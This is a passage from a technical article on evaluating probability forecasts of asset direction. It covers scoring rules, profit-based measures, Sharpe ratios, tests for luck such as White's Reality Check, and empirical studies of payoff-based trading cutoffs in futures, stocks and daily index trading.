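Loss in a fall = ∫ from 0 to p of c dc = p²/2

Averaged over investors whose cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss from a forecast p is half its squared error, in a rise or a fall. The Brier score therefore measures how well the forecast serves these investors as a group. If cutoffs c near 0 and 1 get more weight, in proportion to 1/[c(1 − c)], the result is the logarithmic score, which is −ln p in a rise and −ln(1 − p) in a fall.

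Much of what the Brier score rewards is irrelevant to a single investor, who has only one cutoff, which is near one half for most assets. Suppose the true probability of a rise is 0.50, 0.62, 0.70 or 0.90, each in a quarter of months. One forecaster can tell the 0.70 months from the 0.90 months but gives 0.56 in all the others. A second can tell the 0.50 months from the 0.62 months but gives 0.80 in all the others. The first has the better Brier score, by 0.0032. With a cutoff of 0.571, however, telling 0.70 from 0.90 never changes the investor's position, whereas telling 0.50 from 0.62 lets the investor correctly go long in the 0.62 months, which adds 0.17% a month on average.

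An evaluator who knows roughly where the cutoffs lie can average over that range only, which amounts to replacing any forecast outside the range with its nearest end before calculating the Brier score. With a range of 0.50 to 0.65, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.90 both become 0.65, and the second forecaster has the better score.

Levy and Lopes report the mean absolute error, which averages |p − outcome| without squaring it. This is a poor choice for probabilities. If the true probability of a rise is π, the expected absolute error of a forecast p is

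π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p = π + (1 − 2π)p

which is a straight line in p. When π is above one half, the line slopes down and the best forecast is 1. When π is below one half, the best forecast is 0. Rounding every forecast in the example to 0 or 1 reduces the absolute error from 0.419 to 0.33, while the Brier score rises from 0.21 to 0.33.

The distortion is large enough to matter for close comparisons. If the true probability is always 0.55, a forecaster who says 0.57 has an absolute error 0.4% lower than one who says 0.55. The largest improvement over the benchmark in Levy and Lopes's main table is 0.5%. Their models with the lowest errors may well be better, and the accuracy figures support this, but the lower errors could come from bolder forecasts instead.

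### When error and profit disagree

Companies pay for professional economic forecasts that, by the usual error statistics, are often hardly better than a naive model. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, argued that the problem is the statistics, which are only very weakly related to the profit from using the forecasts. According to Dorfman and McIntosh's summary, the study compared forecasts of Treasury bill rates and found no significant correlation between profit and average squared error. The correlation was often positive, meaning that larger errors went with larger profits. The share of forecasts that got the direction right, however, was significantly correlated with profit.

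Error statistics and tests of directional skill can rank forecasts differently, partly because error statistics depend on scale and direction does not. In a teaching example from The Economics Network, two forecasts have average squared errors of 11 and about 44,558. Their Pesaran-Timmermann statistics are 0.75 and 10.05, so only the second forecast shows directional skill.

Direction is not the whole explanation either. Jordà and Taylor give an example in which an asset returns −2%, −1%, +1% or +2% with equal probability. Signal A predicts the small moves perfectly but the large ones with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Signal B predicts the large moves perfectly and the small ones with an error of the same standard deviation.

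| | Root mean squared error | Right direction | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 7.07 | 79.0% | 0.66% |
| Signal B | 7.07 | 77.0% | 1.04% |

The two signals have the same squared error, and A is right slightly more often, but B earns over 50% more because its mistakes come when little is at stake. *Directional accuracy, forecasting error and the profitability of currency trading* (2015) adds that predicting a currency's direction correctly is neither necessary nor sufficient for a profit. A currency that falls by 0.1% can still be worth holding if it pays enough interest. In the study's simulations, however, profit was more closely related to directional accuracy than to the size of the error.

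Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, make the stronger claim that a trader can profit while estimating an asset's value less accurately than the market. Suppose an asset is worth $10, the market price is $9 and the trader's estimate is $15. The trader's error is five times the market's, but the trader buys and gains $1 on average. While the market has to price every asset, the trader only needs an estimate on the same side of the market price as the true value. If the true value, the market's estimate and the trader's estimate are all drawn at random from the same range, this happens two times out of three.

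The result doesn't depend on random prices, which are an unrealistic test because market prices are usually good estimates. If the errors of the market and the trader are normal and independent, and the trader's are typically twice as large, the trader is still on the right side about 65% of the time. Independence is essential, because a trader whose estimate is the market price plus some noise is right only half the time, however small the noise. Hubáček and Šír therefore propose training models so that their errors are unrelated to the market's, instead of as small as possible. The profit per trade still has to exceed the gap between buying and selling prices, which their simple examples leave out.

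Position size brings accuracy back in. Hubáček and Šír show that a trader who bets the Kelly fraction profits in the long run only if the trader's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. (The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to the logarithmic score.)

Dorfman and McIntosh used the measures to choose among three sources of quarterly hog price forecasts. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, they followed the source that had done best on a given measure over the previous year. Choosing by squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter on one contract, and choosing by past profit earned $669. Choosing by profit adjusted for risk earned between $669 and $911, depending on the risk aversion they assumed. But with 64 quarters and a standard deviation of at least $2,000, each average has a standard error of about $260, so even the largest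 difference could be due to chance.

### Measures of the positions

The fairest measure of a set of positions is the average utility the investor would have received from them, calculated from the actual return each month instead of the averages G and L. For a risk-neutral investor, this is the average return. For other investors, average utility is in units that are hard to interpret, so researchers usually convert it into money.

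The performance fee does this by finding the charge that would make the investor indifferent between a new strategy and a benchmark. Levy and Lopes, following Fleming and colleagues, use the quadratic utility function from their payoff calculations and solve

Σ {(R_new − Φ) − k(R_new − Φ)²} = Σ {R_old − k(R_old)²}, with k = γ/(2(1 + γ))

R is the value at the end of a month of each dollar invested, γ is risk aversion and Φ is the monthly fee, which they convert into a yearly one. To a good approximation,

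Φ ≈ difference in average return − (γ/2) × difference in variance

In the example of 100 forecasts, an investor with a γ of 10 would pay a fee of about 0.32% a month, or 3.9% a year, to switch from always being long to using the derived cutoff. The fee is slightly higher than the 0.30% a month gain in average return because the new strategy also has a slightly lower variance.

The fee adds little to the Sharpe ratio if the strategies all have the same volatility. Levy and Lopes scale every strategy to a volatility of 10% a year before comparing them, so their fees nearly equal the differences in average return and rank the strategies in almost the same order as the Sharpe ratio.

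The Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, doesn't change when the investor borrows or holds some cash. In the example, the annual ratio is 0.90 for the derived cutoff and 0.57 for always being long. Levy and Lopes note that the ratio doesn't account for the investor's risk aversion and that it treats the whole record as one distribution, which makes it a poor measure for strategies whose risk changes over time. Suppose a strategy has a monthly ratio of 0.15 in every month but takes positions three times as large in half of the months as in the other half. Its ratio over the whole record is only 0.134, because the changes in position size add to the overall standard deviation.

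The ratio also does not reflect rare losses that have not happened yet. A strategy that gains 1% in 95% of months and loses 15% in the rest has about a 16% chance of going three years without a loss. Its returns over those years would not vary, so its measured Sharpe ratio would be infinite. Ratios measured from less extreme records are uncertain too. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.35 after the 100 months in the example, which is larger than the gap between 0.57 and 0.90.

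Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from a peak to a later low. A fund that goes from $100 to $120, then $90, $130 and $104 has a maximum drawdown of 25%, from $120 to $90. Unlike the Sharpe ratio, it depends on the order of the returns, and it matters to an investor who might have to sell after a bad run. But it comes from a single episode, so it is a noisy way to compare strategies. It also tends to grow with the length of the record. For a strategy with an average return of zero, it roughly doubles when the record becomes four times as long.

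All these measures should use returns after costs, because costs can erase small differences between rules. Levy and Lopes deduct the cost of changing positions and of replacing expiring futures contracts, with different rates for each type of asset. In the example, if a switch between long and short costs 0.20%, as before, and each month's forecast is unrelated to the last, the investor with the derived cutoff switches in 42% of months and pays 0.084% a month on average. With a cutoff of 0.50, the investor switches in 18% of months and pays 0.036%. The derived cutoff's advantage falls from 0.06% a month to about 0.01%. A better rule would use the no-trade band.

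### Ruling out luck

To compare two rules, an evaluator can subtract one rule's utility or return from the other's each month and test whether the average difference is zero. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed this test in 1995. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, which must allow for correlation between one month's difference and the next. The test also works for squared errors or any other measure that produces a number each period.

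In the example, the derived cutoff differs from the always-long rule only in the 30 months when it gives a short position. The average difference is 0.30% a month with a standard error of 0.39%, so the statistic is 0.78, far below the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires. A difference this large would take about 450 months to become significant. The earlier Pesaran-Timmermann statistic of 2.06 indicates that the forecasts contain information about direction, but 100 months of data are too few to show that using them beats owning the asset, which is what an investor wants to know.

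The choice of what to compare also affects how much data the test needs. Suppose the true probability is 0.55 in half of months and 0.45 in the other half, and a forecaster knows the probability for each month. The Pesaran-Timmermann statistic reaches 1.645 after about 270 months on average. A Diebold-Mariano test comparing the forecaster's Brier score with that of a constant forecast of 0.50 takes about 1,070 months, or 89 years, to reach the same value.

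The best of many rules can look good by chance. Levy and Lopes compare 24 strategies with their benchmark at a cutoff of one half. If 24 rules were all worthless and independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one passed a 5% test. Over 30 years, the best of them would have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.36 on average, even though its true Sharpe ratio was zero. Real strategies overlap a good deal, which makes this effect smaller but harder to calculate.

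Halbert White's Reality Check, published in 2000, handles the overlap by simulation:

1. Calculate each rule's average advantage over the benchmark and note the highest.
2. Create an artificial record by drawing blocks of consecutive months at random, with replacement, using the same months for every rule.
3. Calculate each rule's average advantage in the artificial record, subtract its average advantage in the real record, and note the highest result.
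4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of artificial records whose highest result exceeds the real one from step 1.

Subtracting the real averages in step 3 makes every rule worthless in the simulation, which therefore shows how good the best rule can look by luck alone. Drawing the same months for every rule preserves the correlations between the rules.

The test can also err in the other direction, because adding very poor rules to the set can hide a good one. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by giving clearly inferior rules less influence. Neither test can correct for rules that the researcher tried but left out of the set, or for rules that became well known because they had worked on the same data. An investor who searched 21 cutoffs, seven look-back periods and several types of model has to include every combination in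 the set.

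## What tests of these rules have found

In the most direct test of the rule, Levy and Lopes applied the expected-utility cutoff and a fixed cutoff of one half to the same forecasts, and the fixed cutoff did slightly better.

The test covers 56 futures contracts (12 on stock indices, 25 on commodities, 11 on government bonds and 8 on currencies) from 1983 to September 2020. The size of each position is 40% divided by the contract's recent yearly volatility. The results below are after costs and at a volatility of 10% a year, so a Sharpe ratio of 1 means a return of 10% a year.

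The benchmark, a plain trend rule with a twelve-month look-back, was right about direction 52.3% of the time. The models that average or select among look-back periods were right 53.1% to 53.3% of the time with a probability cutoff of one half.

### The derived cutoff against one half

The best model at that cutoff selects one combination of look-back periods each month and lets its coefficients drift. The next table shows its results at four cutoffs. The fee is the performance fee that an investor with a risk aversion of 10 would be willing to pay to switch from the plain trend rule.

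| Strategy | Sharpe ratio | Yearly fee | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain trend rule | 0.81 | | 25.3% |
| Model, cutoff of one half | 1.23 | 4.25% | 14.8% |
| Model, expected-utility cutoff | 1.11 | 3.02% | 12.5% |
| Model, cutoff searched from 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.24 | 4.39% | 14.6% |
| Model, cutoff searched from 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.09 | 2.78% | 17.9% |

The expected-utility cutoff cost this investor 1.23 percentage points of the fee but reduced the worst loss. The other three models that combine look-back periods show the same pattern on a smaller scale. These are their Sharpe ratios:

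| Cutoff | Averaging, constant coefficients | Averaging, drifting coefficients | Selection, constant coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Expected utility | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Searched, 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Searched, 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.05 |

The expected-utility cutoff also reduced the maximum drawdown of all three, by between 0.6 and 2.5 points. Maximum drawdown depends on a single bad run, so the agreement between models is weaker evidence than it might seem.

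Levy and Lopes also tested 14 models that each used a single look-back period. Compared with a cutoff of one half, the expected-utility cutoff raised the Sharpe ratio of five models, lowered that of seven and left two unchanged. The changes ranged from −0.14 to +0.09.

The paper doesn't test whether any of these differences are statistically significant. Over the almost 38 years of the test, the difference between the two cutoffs' Sharpe ratios would have a standard error of roughly 0.08 if their monthly returns had a correlation of 0.9. The largest gap among the four main models, 0.12, would then be about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The safest reading is that the derived cutoff made no clear difference to returns.

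### Why one half was hard to beat

Even a perfectly known cutoff would have added little in this data. Calculating a cutoff for every contract as before, from the average returns and volatilities that Levy and Lopes list, puts 34 of the 56 within one percentage point of one half. Only six, all on stock indices or bonds, have cutoffs more than three points away, and all six are below one half. (Some labels in the list look misplaced, since it gives the euro a volatility of 51% a year and wheat 8.8%, but this doesn't affect the count.)

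The S&P 500 is one of the six, with a cutoff of 0.463. If its forecasts are calibrated and scatter around the base rate of 0.565 with a standard deviation of four percentage points, about 5% of monthly forecasts would fall between 0.463 and 0.50, where the exact cutoff and a cutoff of one half give opposite positions. Using the exact cutoff would then add about 0.2% a year.

In practice, investors have to estimate the cutoff from past gains and losses, which adds noise. Take a contract whose true cutoff is one half and whose forecasts scatter around it. If the forecasts and the error in the cutoff are both normal, the investor keeps this share of the return that the exact cutoff would earn:

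Share kept = 1/√(1 + s²/v²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimated cutoff and v is the standard deviation of the forecasts. Calibrated forecasts that are right about 53% of the time have a v of about four percentage points. With the standard errors calculated earlier, the investor keeps 54% of the return with 36 months of data, 76% with 120 months and 89% with 360 months.

The actual losses were smaller. The expected-utility versions of the four main models kept 90% to 99% of the Sharpe ratio they had with a cutoff of one half. The lower cutoffs for stock indices and bonds probably made up for some of the noise. The forecasts may also have varied more than assumed in this calculation, in which case errors in the cutoff matter less.

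The results for the searched cutoffs fit this explanation. A search between 0.49 and 0.51 stays close to one half and gives almost the same results. The wider search has more room for error and did worse with all four models.

### Where the gain over the trend rule came from

The better models' lead over the trend rule was much larger than the difference between any two cutoffs. The gap between 0.81 and 1.23 is about two and a half standard errors if the two strategies' monthly returns have a correlation of 0.5. That is fairly strong evidence for a single comparison, but weaker evidence when the model is the best of 24.

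Most of the improvement seems to come from combining several look-back periods, not simply from replacing the trend rule with a probability. The four models that combine look-back periods all had Sharpe ratios above 1, while none of the single look-back models got above 0.93. A regression that uses only the twelve-month look-back had a Sharpe ratio of 0.70 with constant coefficients and 0.61 with drifting ones, both below the plain trend rule.

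With 53.3% accuracy, trading a single contract whose gains and losses are about the same size gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of only about 0.18 before costs. Spreading the same skill over many contracts raises the ratio because their losses partly cancel, but it would take about 40 unrelated contracts to reach 1.17. Futures contracts are related, so the model was probably also right more often when the moves were large.

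The results also depended on the period tested. When markets rebounded sharply from the financial crisis in March 2009, the twelve-month trend rule was still short in many assets that had fallen during 2008. It lost 25.3% between then and June 2010, and Levy and Lopes note that it took until the end of 2014 to recover. Their best model moved towards shorter look-back periods and gained 22.1% over the same period. Those 16 months are under 4% of the test but account for about 31% of the model's total advantage. Without them, the advantage falls from 4.2 to about 3 percentage points a year.

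From July 2010 to September 2020 the model had a Sharpe ratio of 1.10 and the trend rule 0.50, a gap of six percentage points of return a year. This implies that the model's advantage before the crash was only about two points a year, though the estimate is rough because Levy and Lopes rescale the later period separately. Drifting coefficients didn't help after the crash either, as the version with constant coefficients had a Sharpe ratio of 1.18.

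The forecasts for each month used only earlier data, but the researchers chose the method afterwards. By 2021 they knew that trend-following had done badly in sudden reversals, and a method that can switch to shorter look-back periods is a natural response. An investor in 1983 would have had less reason to choose it.

The models improved on the trend rule most in commodities and slightly in bonds. They did about as well as the rule in stock indices and worse in currencies.

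Position sizing can't explain the gap between the models and the trend rule, because both use the same sizes, but it may explain part of the trend rule's profit. Levy and Lopes cite Kim, Tse and Wald (2016), who argue that volatility scaling drives the returns of trend-following.

### Stock markets, where one half is too high

For an asset that gains on average, the derived cutoff is usually below one half and the base rate is above one half. Nyberg and Pönkä tested one half and the base rate as cutoffs, but not the derived cutoff. They forecast the direction of monthly stock returns in the United States and ten other countries. In their main model, the forecast for the US market can influence the forecast for a second country. They estimated the model on rolling 15-year windows and tested it from 1995 to 2010.

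The investor holds stocks when the forecast is above 0.5 and Treasury bills otherwise, with no short positions or trading costs. The two-country model earned the highest return in eight of the ten foreign markets. In the other two, Canada and Sweden, a simpler model that adds last month's US return did best. Buying and holding earned the least in six markets, but the simpler model earned even less in the other four. The two-country model's advantage was weaker when the investor used the average share of positive months as the cutoff. The theory predicts this, because 0.5 is closer to the derived cutoff than that average is.

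The accuracy figures in this study look much better than those for futures. On the data used to fit them, Nyberg and Pönkä's preferred one-country models were right in 54% of months in Japan and 64% in the United States, with the other markets in between. Much of this accuracy comes from stock markets usually rising. A model of the US market using only the dividend yield and the interest rate was right in 61.6% of months, but it scored just 0.016 on a test of directional skill, where 2.7 would be significant at the 10% level. For the UK, the same two variables gave a forecast above 0.5 in every month, so the investor would always have held stocks and the forecast would have had no effect.

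Individual stocks provide clearer evidence against a cutoff of one half. A study by He and colleagues forecasts the direction of returns for more than 30,000 US stocks, using 94 characteristics of each company. Each month from 1987 to 2020, its test strategy ranks the stocks by forecast, buys the top tenth and shorts the bottom tenth. This needs no cutoff, but the results show roughly where one would be.

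In one version they forecast whether a stock will beat the risk-free rate, which is the same as having a positive excess return. These are the results for a logistic regression, with the returns of each group scaled to the volatility of the lowest group:

| Group | Average forecast | Share of returns that were positive | Average monthly excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.35 | 38% | −0.92% |
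| 2 | 0.40 | 43% | −0.62% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 45% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 48% | 0.32% |
| 5 | 0.47 | 50% | 0.55% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 51% | 0.81% |
| 7 | 0.50 | 53% | 1.11% |
| 8 | 0.52 | 55% | 1.62% |
| 9 | 0.54 | 56% | 1.77% |
| 10 (highest) | 0.56 | 57% | 2.19% |

The third group broke even although its stocks had a positive return only 45% of the time. The break-even forecast is therefore about 0.42. An investor with a cutoff of 0.5 would have shorted the fourth, fifth and sixth groups, even though their average returns were positive.

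The cutoff is this low because a stock can more than double but can't lose more than 100%, so rises tend to be larger than falls. The figure is approximate because the average returns give large companies more weight, while the percentages of positive returns count every stock equally. But the gap between 0.42 and 0.50 is much larger than the gap for most futures contracts, and an investor can estimate it far more precisely with thousands of stocks. A payoff-based cutoff therefore looks better suited to stocks than to a single futures contract with a short record.

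Volatility scaling contributed a lot to these returns. In the main version of the study, which forecasts whether a stock will beat the market, the logistic regression's Sharpe ratio was 1.46 with scaling and 1.06 without it. Stocks with high forecasts are much less volatile than stocks with low ones, so without scaling most of the risk comes from the short side. Scaling raises the top group's average return from 1.06% to 1.92% a month by increasing the position in it. An investor would have to borrow to do this, and the study doesn't deduct trading costs.

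The paper's models were right 53.7% to 54.0% of the time. That is little better than always forecasting that a stock will lag the market, which would be right 53.6% of the time because only 46.4% of stocks beat the market in an average month. The forecasts are useful mainly for ranking stocks. Combining them with forecasts of the return itself raised the Sharpe ratio to 1.73, compared with 1.43 for the return forecasts alone.

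### Daily trading and the cost of switching

Chronopoulos and colleagues recalculate their payoff-based cutoff every day for an investor who trades the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2016. Their best forecasting model combines a volatility forecast with the daily change in Google searches for "s&p 500".

They ran the test once with a choice between the index and Treasury bills, and once with the 150% long and 100% short positions described earlier. These are the Sharpe ratios after costs:

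| Forecast | Index or bills | Long or short |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility model with search data | 0.324 | 0.583 |
| Volatility model without search data | 0.281 | 0.493 |
| Model based on the previous day's direction | 0.289 | −0.317 |
| Base rate | 0.004 | −0.317 |
| Buy and hold | 0.317 | 0.317 |

Without short selling, the best model barely beat buying and holding, returning 5.3% a year compared with 4.1%, with lower volatility. A cost of 6.2 basis points (0.062%) per trade, about twice the cost used in the test, would have eliminated the profit. With short selling, the break-even cost was 8.5 basis points.

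Chronopoulos and colleagues report p-values from White's Reality Check of 0.093 without short selling and 0.057 with it. The first is hard to reconcile with the small gap between the Sharpe ratios of 0.324 and 0.317, because a single Sharpe ratio measured over 12 years has a standard error of about 0.29.

Strangely, all six rival models had exactly the same return with short selling, −7.1% a year. Their volatility was the same as the index's, and their Sharpe ratio was the index's with the sign reversed. This is what would happen if all six had been short every day.

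Trading costs may be part of the reason. The index's average excess return was about 0.03% a day, while switching between the index and bills costs 0.06%. An investor who starts in bills, uses the base rate as the forecast and counts only one day's gain will therefore never buy. The base-rate strategy had a volatility of only 0.1% a year, so it seems to have stayed in bills throughout. Going from the short position to the 150% long position gains about 0.075% a day on average, only slightly more than the cost. A slightly lower estimate or some risk aversion could keep the investor short.

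These models would probably have done better with a cutoff of one half. The index beat the risk-free rate on more than half of the days, so an investor who used the base rate would have held the index almost all the time and earned about as much as by buying and holding. The problem is the way this version charges the whole cost of a switch against a single day, not the idea of a payoff-based cutoff.

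The profits from short selling probably came from short-term reversals in daily returns, or partly from luck. Chronopoulos and colleagues attribute their success to forecasting volatility, but changes in volatility alone are no reason to go short while the average return is positive. Their model also forecasts the average return from the previous day's return, and successive daily returns had a correlation of −0.10. After a 2% rise, the expected return for the next day is about −0.17%, which is enough to justify a short position.

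### Recent tests with machine learning

Newer tests often set their cutoffs in simpler ways. *CGCMA* (2026) tests a machine-learning model that combines different kinds of data. The investor goes long at a probability of 0.55 or more, goes short at 0.45 or less and otherwise stays out of the market. These cutoffs treat rises and falls as equally large. A band of this width would suit an asset whose rises and falls average 1% when trading costs 0.10%, but the study assumes that trading is free. The study also multiplies its Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of test periods, so a longer test gives a higher figure even if the strategy is no better. The figure is useful for comparing models on the same data but not for comparisons with other studies.

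*Forecasting Economically Significant Bitcoin Moves* (2026) comes closer to a payoff-based rule. It forecasts whether Bitcoin will move by more than 5%, and replaces the usual threshold of 0.5 with the one that earned the highest profit on a separate set of data. It calculates profit by adding 5% for each correct trade and subtracting a cost of 0.1% for every trade.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the cutoff can be calculated from those payoffs without a search. A trade is worthwhile when p × 5% is more than 0.1%, so the cutoff is 0.02, and the investor should trade on almost any forecast. The cutoff is this low because the calculation assumes that a wrong trade loses only the fee. If a wrong trade also lost 2% on average from price moves, the cutoff would be 2.1/(4.9 + 2.1), or 0.30, so a search for the most profitable cutoff also depends on accurate payoffs.

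Tests of language models have been discouraging so far. In a study by Yang and colleagues using the Prophet Arena benchmark, OpenAI's o3 had the best Sharpe ratio, at −0.013 per event.

Many of these tests are also too short to show much. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a 139-day test of trading strategies that were registered in advance. The researchers had recorded 545 earlier trials, so they compared each strategy's Sharpe ratio with the highest that 545 worthless strategies would be expected to produce by chance. This method, the deflated Sharpe ratio, comes from Bailey and López de Prado (2014). For one strategy the threshold was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.2 annualized, and none of the strategies came close. The researchers counted 1,620 trials for strategies they explored later, which raises the daily threshold to about 0.29.

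This threshold is probably too high, because the method treats the trials as independent and many of the 545 weren't trading strategies. But the test would have been weak even without the correction for multiple trials. Over 139 days, a yearly Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.35, so a single strategy needs a ratio above 2.2 to pass a one-sided 5% test.
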